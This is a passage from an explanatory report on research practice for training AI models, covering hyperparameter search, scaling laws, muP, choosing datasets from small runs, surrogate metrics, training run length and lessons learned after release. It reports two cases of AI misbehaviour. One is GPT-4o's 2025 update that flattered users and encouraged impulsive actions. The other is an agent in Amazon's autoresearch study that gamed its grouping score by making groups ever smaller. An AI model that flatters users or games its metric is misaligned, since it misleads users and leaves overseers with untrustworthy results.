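The schedule reduces final quality little or not at all if the last phase is long enough. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) reports an almost perfect match with cosine when the rate fell over the last 20% of training. *IMU-1* (2026) found the same for a small language model, with a loss of 3.125 under both schedules. A final phase of 10% gave 3.234 and one of 30% gave 3.172. The 10% result is odd because the loss was 3.188 with no final phase at all, so noise or some other difference between the runs may have affected these results. *The Surprising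 Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) finds on theoretical grounds that lowering the rate over the whole run is best if the peak rate is fully tuned.

Sometimes the constant phase alone gives the right ranking. Topollai and Choromanska compared warmup lengths before and after a final phase of 5,000 updates. The best length stayed the same in 22 of 30 cases, and about nine in ten pairs of lengths kept their order. Where the best length changed, it became longer. But each comparison used runs with the same peak learning rate. A sweep over learning rates needs the copies more, because different rates hide different amounts of progress.

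### Language models against classical tuning

Besides early stopping, which decides how long to train each setting, a sweep needs a way to choose which settings to try. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with classical methods on Karpathy's autoresearch task. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one GPU, split into five-minute runs, and the team repeated each search with three seeds.

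Most methods could change only 14 settings. The classical ones included TPE, which estimates where good settings tend to lie, and CMA-ES, which draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts it towards those that score well. In a hybrid, CMA-ES proposed the settings, but on 30% of the runs a language model was given CMA-ES's state and could replace its proposal. The table gives some of the scores, starting from about 0.991, and lower is better.

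| Method | Best score (average and spread) |
|---|---|
| Hybrid of CMA-ES and Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 |
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, free to edit the code | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, free to edit the code | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 |
| Random search | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, limited to the 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that language models work best as a complement to classical methods. The evidence for the hybrid is fairly good, since it scored 0.9766 even with a model of 0.8 billion parameters. There is only weak evidence that classical methods beat a strong agent, because the gap between TPE and Claude Opus 4.6 is far smaller than the spread between seeds. Newer models may also do better, as Claude Fable 5 did on Prime Intellect's speedrun task.

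In one run, CMA-ES proposed processing 133,143 tokens per step, and the language model changed this to 131,072, a power of two that suits the hardware. The language model also chose a type of attention that needs less memory. CMA-ES could have found these changes only through scores, because it has no built-in information about chips or attention. But when the 27-billion-parameter model made 80% of the choices instead of 30%, the hybrid's score worsened to 0.9902.

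The study left out Hyperband and other methods that stop runs early, so it doesn't show whether an agent can beat them. It also didn't count the language models' inference time, which matters when a run lasts five minutes but hardly at all when it lasts a day. Longer runs might also favour language models because classical methods start with no information about the task and rely on results from earlier runs. They had about 300 results to use in this study, but would have only seven after a week of day-long runs on one machine.

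## When does a small model's result predict a large model's?

Stopping weak runs early shortens a sweep, but every run still trains a full-size model. Testing on a smaller model saves far more compute. If the training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, compute grows with the square of the model's size, so a model a tenth as large needs about a hundredth of the compute. However, the test then measures a different model from the one that matters.

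Researchers can replace a large run with small ones in three ways. A scaling law is a curve fitted to the losses of several small models and extended to the large one. Maximal update parametrization (muP) rescales a network so that the best learning rate for a narrow version is close to the best for a wide one. Direct ranking means comparing the options at one small size and choosing the best. All three can mislead when an option's advantage changes with size. In the largest study of training data, small runs led to the wrong choice of dataset about one time in five.

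### Extending a curve

The usual scaling law, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, describe it, gives the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Researchers estimate E and the other four constants from small runs. If N and D always grow in the best proportion, the formula reduces to one that depends only on the compute C, counted in arithmetic operations:

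L(C) = E + K/C^γ.

Suppose that runs of 10^17 and 10^18 operations end with losses of 3.75 and 3.40, and that the floor is 1.9, the value Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used for their own models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The losses are 1.85 and 1.50 above the floor, so ten times the compute reduced the loss above the floor to 81% of its previous size (γ is about 0.09). Reaching 10^22 operations takes four more tenfold increases, which would reduce the loss above the floor to 1.50 × 0.81⁴, or about 0.65. The forecast loss is therefore 2.55.

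The forecast depends on the loss floor, which is hard to estimate from small runs. With a floor of 1.7, the same two runs give a forecast of 2.50, and with a floor of 2.1 they give 2.60. Even a difference of 0.05 matters, because lowering the loss from 2.55 to 2.50 on this curve takes more than twice the compute.

Lourie, Cho and their co-authors tested how far such forecasts hold by fitting laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checking them on models of up to 268 million. The forecasts held up to that size, about eight times the largest model used for fitting. When they extended the curves much further, laws fitted to different samples of runs diverged because each sample implied a different floor.

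A good fit also takes much more tuning than most researchers do. No reliable scaling law appeared with 4 or 16 hyperparameter configurations per model size. With 64, a law was visible but imprecise, and only 256 gave an accurate one. Small models are harder to tune than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. But a model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one GPU, so 256 runs take at most eleven days on one GPU, or an hour on 256 GPUs.

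Poor fits to small-scale results have misled researchers before. In 2020, an influential scaling law from Kaplan and colleagues implied that parameters should grow much faster than data, so developers trained several large models on too little text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate, or about 20 tokens per parameter. Later work traced the disagreement to choices that matter most in small models, such as the length of warmup and whether to count certain parameters. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 2023 levels of compute, the corrected balance made training 3.7 times as efficient. Within the range of sizes that Kaplan's team tested, models trained by either rule perform almost equally well, so small runs did little to reveal the error.

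### Keeping the best learning rate in place

muP answers a narrower question than a scaling law, namely which settings the large model should use. Each unit in a network adds up its inputs after multiplying each one by a weight. A training step changes all the weights at once, and the changes line up with the inputs, so their effects add up instead of cancelling. With AdamW, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate, however wide the layer is. Doubling the width therefore roughly doubles the effect of a step on the unit's output, and a learning rate that suited the narrow network may be too high for the wide one.

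Under muP, researchers set each layer's starting weights and learning rate so that a training step changes the layer's output by about the same amount at every width. For AdamW, this makes the inner layers' learning rate inversely proportional to width. If the best rate is 0.004 at a width of 256, the rule gives 0.0005 at 2,048. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) turned this into a method for tuning a small model and copying its settings to a large one without further tuning. The method worked in tests on translation, language modelling and image classification.

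The muP rule for scaling the learning rate with width differs between optimizers. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) derived versions for Muon and several related methods in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. For Muon, the learning rate in a square inner layer doesn't change with width. In tests on widths from 128 to 4,096, scaling the settings by muP worked better than copying them unchanged for every optimizer. The best learning rate still drifted with width for some optimizers, which needed extra corrections.

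Qiu and colleagues warn that the learning rate may need a further adjustment when widths are more than ten times apart, because another team found in larger sweeps with Adam that the muP rate was considerably too high. The original muP theory also keeps weight decay constant, whereas dividing it by the width worked better in their experiments.

### Do Muon's gains shrink with size?

These scaling rules are central to a disagreement about optimizers. Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimizers and found that the best ones, including Muon, were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. A scaling law fitted to their results predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. They also found that many earlier claims of a twofold speedup came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Correcting only the learning rate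 in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model.

Qiu and colleagues replied with a different result three months later. With muP and weight decay divided by the width, Muon and two related optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they scaled Muon's learning rate by the rule that suits AdamW, its speedup at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1. A small mistake has such a large effect because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. They estimate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute, which is as large as Muon's entire advantage.

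The reply shows that scaling hyperparameters poorly can make the gain shrink as models grow, but not that this happened in the earlier study. Wen and colleagues fitted formulas for how the best settings change with model size and data, rather than simply copying settings from small models, and confirmed the AdamW formula with a full sweep at 1.2 billion parameters. They also measured the 1.1× speedup on models trained with eight times the usual amount of data, while Qiu and colleagues used the usual amount. Still, the forecast for 7 billion parameters looks too pessimistic, since Muon has matched or beaten AdamW at 30 and 72 billion.

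The amount of data can also change the ranking. Wen and colleagues found Muon best at up to four times the usual number of tokens per parameter, but two other optimizers, SOAP and Kron, overtook it at eight times. A laboratory that plans to train on a lot of data per parameter could therefore pick the wrong optimizer if it runs its small tests at the usual ratio.

### Picking a dataset from small runs

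Researchers often choose training data by direct ranking. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often this works by training models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the winner at a small size also won at 1 billion parameters, judging by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The winner at 150 million parameters also won at 1 billion in about 80% of the 300 pairs, and each 150-million-parameter run took about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run.

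Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of a scaling law for choosing between datasets, and none made better decisions than ranking the datasets at one model size with the same compute. A scaling law should have an advantage because, unlike a ranking at one size, it can predict that one dataset will overtake another. The datasets' trends did cross often, but real crossings were hard to tell from noise. Random seeds alone could shift a large model's accuracy on a benchmark by as much as 2 percentage points.

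Measuring the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, instead of its accuracy, helped more. Accuracy counts an answer as right or wrong, and small models get hard questions wrong almost regardless of their training data. The probability can still reveal a difference between datasets. On two programming benchmarks, this change took small models' results from almost useless to about 80% correct in predicting which dataset would be better. It didn't help on two mathematics benchmarks.

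Some wrong rankings come from how data teams set up their tests. They usually train every small model with the same hyperparameters, but the team that trains the large model then tunes them for the chosen dataset. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 125 million parameters on two versions of one dataset, with duplicates removed more strictly in one than in the other. A slight increase in the learning rate reversed their ranking.

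Their remedy is to train the small models with a very low learning rate. After one training step with learning rate η, the loss on validation data changes by approximately

−η · a + (η²/2) · b,

where a measures how well the step on the training data also serves the validation data, and b depends on how sharply the loss curves. When η is tiny, the first term dominates, and the comparison depends mostly on the data. Across 23 datasets, a learning rate at least thirty times lower than normal raised the rank correlation between the small model and a fully tuned model of 1 billion parameters to above 0.95. This is much better than the usual practice, but both rankings used the loss on the same validation text, so the result doesn't show which dataset gives a model better abilities.

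Performance on downstream tasks is often hard to predict from loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, it fluctuated, showed no trend, jumped suddenly or got worse. The same task could also behave differently in two studies, as with a test of common-sense questions that gave an erratic curve in one and a clean curve in the other.

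### Gains that grow with size

A small test can also understate a good idea's value. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. They calculated how many times as much compute an LSTM needs to reach the same loss.

| Point of comparison | Transformer's advantage |
|---|---|
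| Loss of 5.3 | 7.9x |
| Loss of 4.4 | 29x |
| Compute typical of 2017 | About 77x |
| Compute typical of 2023 (early transformer) | 352x |

Gundlach and colleagues found that most later improvements to the transformer, such as different ways of normalizing its internal values, helped about equally at every size they tested. They attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer itself and the corrected balance between parameters and data. The benefit of both changes grows with compute.

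The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figure for 2023 comes from extending a curve across several orders of magnitude, much further than Lourie and Cho's team found safe. Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the gap. But the two changes still accounted for most of the reconstructed gains when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two curves' slopes by 25%.

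They also point out that some ideas might hurt at small scale but help at large scale. Suppose a new architecture is 0.8 times as efficient as the old one at 10^18 operations, but its relative efficiency grows by 30% with every tenfold increase in compute. It would match the old one just before 10^19 operations and be five times as efficient at 10^25. A researcher who ranked the two by their results at 10^18 would reject the new one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper on automated AI research, similarly concludes that if better algorithms help mainly at large scale, finding them faster brings limited gains until there is enough training compute to use them.

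### Forecasting a long reinforcement learning run

In RL, researchers can forecast the end of a run from its beginning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that a model's success rate on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

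The formula shows how a method that leads early can later fall behind. Suppose two methods start at 30% and B is 1 for both. The first has a ceiling of 50% and makes half its gain by 1,000 GPU-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 60% but needs 3,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain. After 2,000 GPU-hours, the first leads by 43% to 42%. They are level at 3,000, and after 100,000 the second leads by 59% to 50%. Khatri and colleagues saw this pattern with larger batches and longer answers, which both slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling.

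In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 100,000. For a larger model, the first 16,000 GPU-hours were enough to forecast the results up to 45,000. The ceiling varied by about 0.02 across three repeated runs, so the method can't distinguish recipes whose ceilings differ by less than that. It also works only for stable recipes, and it saves less time than a small pretraining run does, because a forecast from the halfway point still requires completing half the run.

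### When a proxy is valid

Medical researchers have the same problem when they measure the size of a tumour instead of waiting to see how long patients live. They call the early measurement a surrogate outcome. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out when it is safe to use one. As *Informed decision‐making*, a review of these methods, explains, the surrogate has to predict the true outcome and also capture all of the treatment's influence on it. For a research decision, let Z be the option, S the result of the small run and Y the result of the large one. The main condition is then

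P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S).

Once we know how well an option did in the small run, knowing which option it was should not change our forecast for the large run.

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) combines several early measurements into a single forecast of the long-term outcome, because one measurement rarely captures everything. In a study of a job-training programme in California, Athey and colleagues showed that researchers could have used employment over the first six quarters instead of waiting nine years. The method requires a second condition, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) calls comparability. The relationship between the early measurements and the outcome must be the same in the new case as in the past cases used to estimate it.

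The choice between two versions of the transformer comes close to meeting the main condition. Normalization layers keep the numbers inside a network in a steady range. The original transformer had them after each block of computation (post-norm), while later ones have them before (pre-norm). It took the field nearly three years to settle on pre-norm. Lourie, Cho and their co-authors reached the same answer with models of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, using about as much compute as a handful of runs at 1 billion. They kept the training data the same, and models with equal loss had similar accuracy on benchmarks whichever version they used, so knowing the version added nothing to a forecast based on loss.

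The step from small to large models was less secure. The fitted curves put post-norm ahead at sizes beyond those tested if each version has its own floor, but pre-norm stays ahead if both have the same floor. The team preferred pre-norm because it did better where the curves were most reliable and was easier to tune. They knew the right answer in advance, so this is a weaker test than a real forecast.

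Choosing between datasets by loss can violate the condition. Lourie, Hu and Cho measured loss on program code for models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a benchmark about completing everyday descriptions, the C4 models did much better even when their loss was worse, so a forecast based on loss alone would have been less accurate than one that also used the dataset. On another task, measuring loss on web text instead of code reversed which collection looked better. For this reason, the normalization study recommends its method only for changes to the model, with the data held fixed.

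In the worst case, a change improves the surrogate but harms the true outcome, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of a change to an online service that makes loyal users more active but slightly puts off users who are close to leaving. Total activity rises in the short term, but more people eventually cancel. Similarly, a short warmup can lower the loss of a short training run but raise the loss of a long one.

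### What happens when a loop optimizes the proxy

An automated loop may use its proxy thousands of times, which has advantages as well as risks. Suppose that the small-run and large-run results of a set of candidates both follow a bell curve. An 80% chance of ranking a pair correctly, as in *DataDecide*, then corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81. The best of 1,000 candidates in the small test would score about 3.2 standard deviations above average in that test and about 2.6 above average in the large run. The best of ten candidates tested at full size would score only about 1.5 above average. In this simple model, 1,000 small tests beat ten large ones whenever the correlation is above 0.47.

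*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), a study of experiments at Netflix, also favours fast tests. It concludes that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, being able to run more tests with a short-term surrogate outweighs the greater reliability of waiting for long-term results.

But the calculation assumes that the correlation stays the same however hard the loop searches. A loop that learns from its results will look for whatever raises the score, including changes that help only small models or short runs. If these differ from the changes used to validate the proxy, comparability fails. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a policy optimized directly for revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing policy. A surrogate index built to predict revenue over 18 months worked better. The same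 problem may explain why the agents' weak-to-strong method brought no measurable gain on Claude Sonnet 4.

Errors also build up when a loop keeps each winning change and builds on it. Suppose it keeps 50 changes, each with an 80% chance of helping the large model and a 20% chance of hurting it by the same amount. On average, 40 help and 10 hurt, so the large model gets 60% of the gain it would get if all 50 helped. The real figure could be lower, because most improvements late in a search are small, and small differences are the hardest to rank correctly.

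Changes that help separately may help less together. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from individual changes, they got a 21.7-fold efficiency improvement over the LSTM, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. A loop that tests many changes separately and merges the winners can overestimate the combined gain in the same way, while a loop that measures each change on top of the previous ones avoids this error.

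A loop can limit these errors by testing its best candidates at several sizes. With data growing in step with parameters, one run at 1 billion parameters costs as much as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. Suppose a loop has enough compute for four runs at 1 billion and spends a quarter of it at each size:

| Model size | Runs | Ideas tested | Configurations per idea |
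|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 65,536 | 256 | 256 |
| 34 million | 1,024 | 16 | 64 |
| 134 million | 64 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Larger models are easier to tune, so they can be tested with fewer configurations. The loop must wait for four rounds of results, but only the last takes as long as a run at 1 billion parameters. Each round also tests the proxy, since the loop can compare the rankings at two sizes. If the ideas' ranking changes completely between 34 and 134 million parameters, more tests at 4 million are unlikely to help, and the loop needs a better proxy or larger models.

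## Why do large training runs take weeks or months, and what is learned only after them?

Small runs can narrow down the candidates, but a developer eventually has to train the large model. That takes weeks or months because training is a chain of updates. Each update uses a batch of text to adjust the parameters, and the next one starts from the result, so it can't begin until the previous one has finished. Therefore,

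run time = number of updates × time per update.

Larger batches reduce the number of updates, and more chips reduce the time each update takes, but both have diminishing returns. So far, though, runs have lasted for months mainly because developers have used extra chips to train bigger models rather than to finish sooner.

Important questions about a model remain unanswered when training ends. Testing an agent on a week-long task takes a week, and some faults appear only when people start using the model.

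### The arithmetic of one run

Meta's Llama 3 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, is old by now, but few training runs of its size have such complete records. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's own account, reports that training took 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the model must have processed about 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta doubled the batch size twice during training.

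| Part of the run | Tokens per update | Updates | Time on 16,384 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 252 million tokens | 4 million | 63 | Under 2 minutes |
| Up to 2.87 trillion tokens | 8 million | 359,000 | 12 days |
| The rest | 16 million | 798,000 | 55 days |

The total of about 1.16 million updates is close to the 1.2 million Meta had scheduled. Each GPU carried out about 400 trillion operations per second, so an update on 16 million tokens took about six seconds, and the whole run comes to 67 days.

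The real run took longer than the calculated 67 days. Hardware faults caused most of the 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, which came about once every three hours. Software handled nearly all of them, and the GPUs still spent over 90% of the time on useful training. At 90%, the 67 days would become 75. The run also took longer because part of it used only half as many GPUs.

### Why larger batches stop helping

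A batch gives only an estimate of the direction in which the loss falls fastest. When the batch is small, the estimate is noisy, and doubling the batch makes each update almost twice as useful. Once the estimate is accurate, more data adds little. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) describes this with a quantity called the gradient noise scale, b_noise. In its simplified model, an update with batch size b lowers the loss by

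ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + b_noise/b),

where ΔL_max is the improvement from an infinitely large batch. The critical batch size, beyond which larger batches bring rapidly diminishing returns, equals b_noise. The formula implies the following trade-off between updates and data for reaching the same loss.

| Batch size, relative to the critical size | Updates, relative to the minimum | Data, relative to the minimum |
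|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 16 | 1.06 | 17 |

Increasing the batch size from the critical size to 16 times that size cuts the number of updates by slightly less than half but requires 8.5 times as much computation.

Teams can measure the noise scale during a run with almost no extra computation. Groups of chips each calculate a gradient from their own share of the batch, and the software averages these gradients. Noise makes the separate gradients larger than their average, so teams can use the difference in size to measure the noise. The measured noise scale also depends on the learning rate, so it means little if the learning rate is badly tuned.

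*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured the critical batch size more directly on OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. In both, it was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off. A run can therefore start with small batches and enlarge them later, as Meta's did. Trained this way, the 1-billion-parameter model reached a slightly better loss than in its original run, with 43% fewer updates.

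Many runs could use larger batches. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) trained a model on 10.4 billion tokens with batches ranging from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. Going from the smallest batch to the largest cut the number of updates from about 40,000 to about 5,000. The best achievable loss changed by no more than 0.004, provided the learning rate rose with the batch size.

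Larger batches can't fully make up for longer training, however. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula from earlier measurements, in which the critical batch size depends mainly on the total number of training tokens D:

B* = 22.91 · D^0.47.

Ten times as much data raises the critical batch size only about threefold. A run that uses the critical batch size therefore needs 3.4 times as many updates, which still have to happen one after another.

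### Why more chips stop helping

Splitting an update among more chips speeds it up only while each chip has enough work to do. When Meta doubled its GPUs from 8,192 to 16,384 but kept the batch at 16 million tokens, each GPU slowed from 430 to 400 trillion operations per second, so training became 1.86 times as fast.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how far training can be divided among more chips. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to load one byte from its main memory, so it stays busy only if it uses each number many times. When a matrix is divided among more chips, each chip gets a smaller piece and can reuse each number fewer times. The chips also have to exchange their results over a network, which is slower than main memory.

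Even unlimited bandwidth would leave a minimum time per update. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified model, every layer needs two matrix multiplications on the way forward and the equivalent of two more on the way back. Each takes at least about 9 microseconds, including communication, however many chips share the work. For a network with L layers, an update therefore takes at least

4 × L × 9 microseconds.

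For Llama 3 405B, which has 126 layers, that is about 4.5 milliseconds, less than a thousandth of the six seconds an update took. Bandwidth becomes a problem long before this limit does.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that in a three-month training run, chips begin to spend much of their time waiting for data at about 10^28 operations, and that runs beyond about 10^31 operations cannot be completed in three months. They expected the largest runs to reach 10^28 operations around 2027 if growth continued at its 2024 rate. Faster networks, larger batches, or models with fewer but wider layers could raise both limits.

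In their formula, the largest efficient run grows with the square of the time available, so a run of Llama 3 405B's size could have finished in as little as about a week without becoming inefficient, on roughly ten times as many GPUs. The estimate of a week is very rough, because the limit on compute is uncertain by a factor of ten or more, which makes the time uncertain by a factor of at least three.

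### How long is worth training?

Training runs have become longer even as clusters have grown. The research group Epoch AI found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year across 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute at release. Longer training has contributed about a third of the growth in scale since 2018. For notable AI models of all kinds since 2010, Epoch AI puts the yearly factor at 1.2.

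Epoch AI also argues that runs longer than about nine months aren't worth making. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. An earlier start gives more training time, but commits the run to older chips and methods. If progress makes a dollar of training more effective at a rate g, a run of length T achieves a result proportional to

T · e^(−gT),

which is highest at T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much for the same money. This gives g = ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 per year, and a best length of 8.6 months. The plausible range is 6 to 14 months. On the current trend, frontier runs would reach 8.6 months around May 2027, which implies that they last seven or eight months at the end of 2026. That figure extends a trend and doesn't come from measured runs.

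By the same formula, a run of six months or a year achieves about 94% as much as one of the best length, 8.6 months, and a run of three months achieves 67%. A developer who stops after six months therefore loses little and gets the result 2.6 months sooner.

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* tested an earlier version of the argument and concluded that two of its assumptions were false. Past runs were consistent with all of the proposed limits except the shortest, but the data did not support the model's account of how researchers choose a run's length. Epoch AI now thinks that developers can add new chips during a run, and Meta changed Llama 3's training data partway through. A long run therefore depends less on its starting conditions than the formula assumes.

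The argument still holds as a rough upper limit, but it explains little about the run lengths developers choose. The limit falls as progress speeds up. If algorithms became 6 times as efficient each year, which is the top of Epoch AI's range, the best run length would be under six months.

### What a run reveals before it ends

The training software records the loss after every update, so a sudden jump shows up within seconds. Meta saw few jumps in Llama 3 405B and never had to correct one. Monitoring can also reveal faulty hardware, although some faults are hard to find. A single slow GPU can hold up thousands of others while appearing to work normally, and six of the interruptions came from chips that had silently corrupted data.

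Teams also save and test checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model. Near the end of pretraining, Meta used six stages to teach Llama 3 405B to handle longer texts. Before each increase in length, the team checked that the model had recovered its performance on short texts and could find a piece of information planted in a text of the current length.

Meta also adjusted the data during the run, adding more mathematics, more non-English text and newer web pages, and using less of the data it had come to consider poor. Such changes may improve the model, but, as with Muon in Kimi K2, only a second run of the same size could show how much each one contributed.

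A checkpoint also can't show how the model will behave after post-training. Llama 3 went through six rounds of post-training, each with new human ratings and new examples from the latest models. The team had to choose its pretraining data long before it could see the result of the sixth round.

### When the test takes as long as the task

When an agent works for days, evaluating it can become the longest wait. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher known for work on reasoning models, made this point in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a 2025 podcast interview. If a model takes three weeks to answer, evaluating it takes at least three weeks, and researchers often need the result before they can choose the next experiment. Ten successive rounds of changes to an agent tested on a week-long task therefore take ten weeks, even with many copies running in parallel.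 Brown called this the strongest case for expecting AI progress to take a long time.

The problem has grown as agents work for longer. Brown (2026) notes in the lecture slides *RL for LLMs* that the only way to be certain what a model does after a month is to run it for a month. Brown adds in No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026) that OpenAI releases a new model every two or three months, so nobody runs a model long enough to find its limits before the next one arrives.

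A shorter test is enough if scores soon stop improving. METR notes that a score at a fixed budget is less useful when agents keep improving with larger budgets. Brown cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models were still improving after 100 million tokens. Brown suggests measuring how quickly scores rise up to a practical budget and extrapolating from there, but acknowledges that little research has been done on this.

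Such projections would have to differ by task. A model can solve any sudoku by trial and error if it has enough time, but more time won't help it recall a date it never learned.

The same difficulty applies to safety tests, which should finish before the model is released. According to Brown's slides, these tests usually use less than $100 of computing, whereas a government that wanted to misuse a model could easily spend $10 million. Testing for months would delay the release by months, which competition discourages.

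### What OpenAI learned after releasing a model

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then widely used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the checks before release did not prevent this.

The automated evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI then ran a small A/B test, comparing the reactions of users who got the update with those of users who didn't. Those who got it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the positive numbers and released the update. None of its release tests measured sycophancy.

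The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The problem was clear by Sunday. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

User feedback arrived quickly in this case, and OpenAI had collected some before the release. But the A/B test measured whether people liked the model, and people may like flattery. Training for the update had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward, and OpenAI's A/B tests used the same kind of rating as one measure, so the test partly measured what the training had aimed for. Running it for longer might only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

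OpenAI also suspects that several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own caused the problem in combination. It has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a release on the basis of expert judgement, even when the metrics look good.

Other effects on users may take much longer to appear. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the same post, so even a fault that lasts a few days can reach many of them.

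### Offline gains and live results

Online shops and search services can test a change offline, on records of past behaviour, before trying it on live users. These offline tests are fast enough for an automated search. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks of applying Karpathy's autoresearch method to two parts of Amazon's book recommendations. One part finds books similar to those a customer has bought, and the other sorts books into groups.

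| | Finding similar books | Grouping books |
|---|---|---|
| Time per experiment | 9 to 19 hours | 6 to 52 minutes |
| Number of experiments | Over 60 | Over 150 |
| Offline score after hand-tuning | 3.79% | 0.348 |
| Best offline score with agents | 6.90% | 0.735 |
| Live result | None yet | None yet |

The first score is how often a customer's next purchase was among the six books the system ranked as most similar. The second measures how alike the books in a group are.

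The team handled failures differently in the two parts because the experiments took different amounts of time. When an experiment took minutes, the system could undo a bad change afterwards. When it took up to 19 hours, a separate AI agent corrected the code before each run. On its first use, this agent fixed 14 bugs, one of which would have made an eight-GPU job run on one GPU for more than ten hours.

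The offline gain shrank before any live test. The 6.90% came from the best of 11 evaluation dates, and the average was 6.18%, which lowers the improvement over hand-tuning from 1.82-fold to 1.63-fold. In the other part, the agent found that it could raise its score by splitting the books into ever smaller groups, which made the grouping useless, so the researchers had to add limits.

Live pilots of both parts were under way when the paper appeared, so it is unknown whether the changes help customers or Amazon. The offline test can't show this because it uses purchases by people who never saw the new recommendations. A system could get better at predicting what people would have bought anyway without leading them to buy more.

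Other companies report encouraging live results, but far fewer of them. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes agents that improved a search-ranking model, using offline scores as a fast signal. In a live test, the changes raised the number of searches by 0.23%, and several of the changes were ideas the team had never tried. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) reports 636 offline experiments in about 25 days, but live results from only five launch reviews. In *AutoLR* (2026), agents do the research until a candidate is ready for a live test, and people decide whether to run the test and whether to release the change to everyone.

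Small live gains also take a lot of users to detect. By a standard rule of thumb, an A/B test needs about

16 · (σ/δ)²

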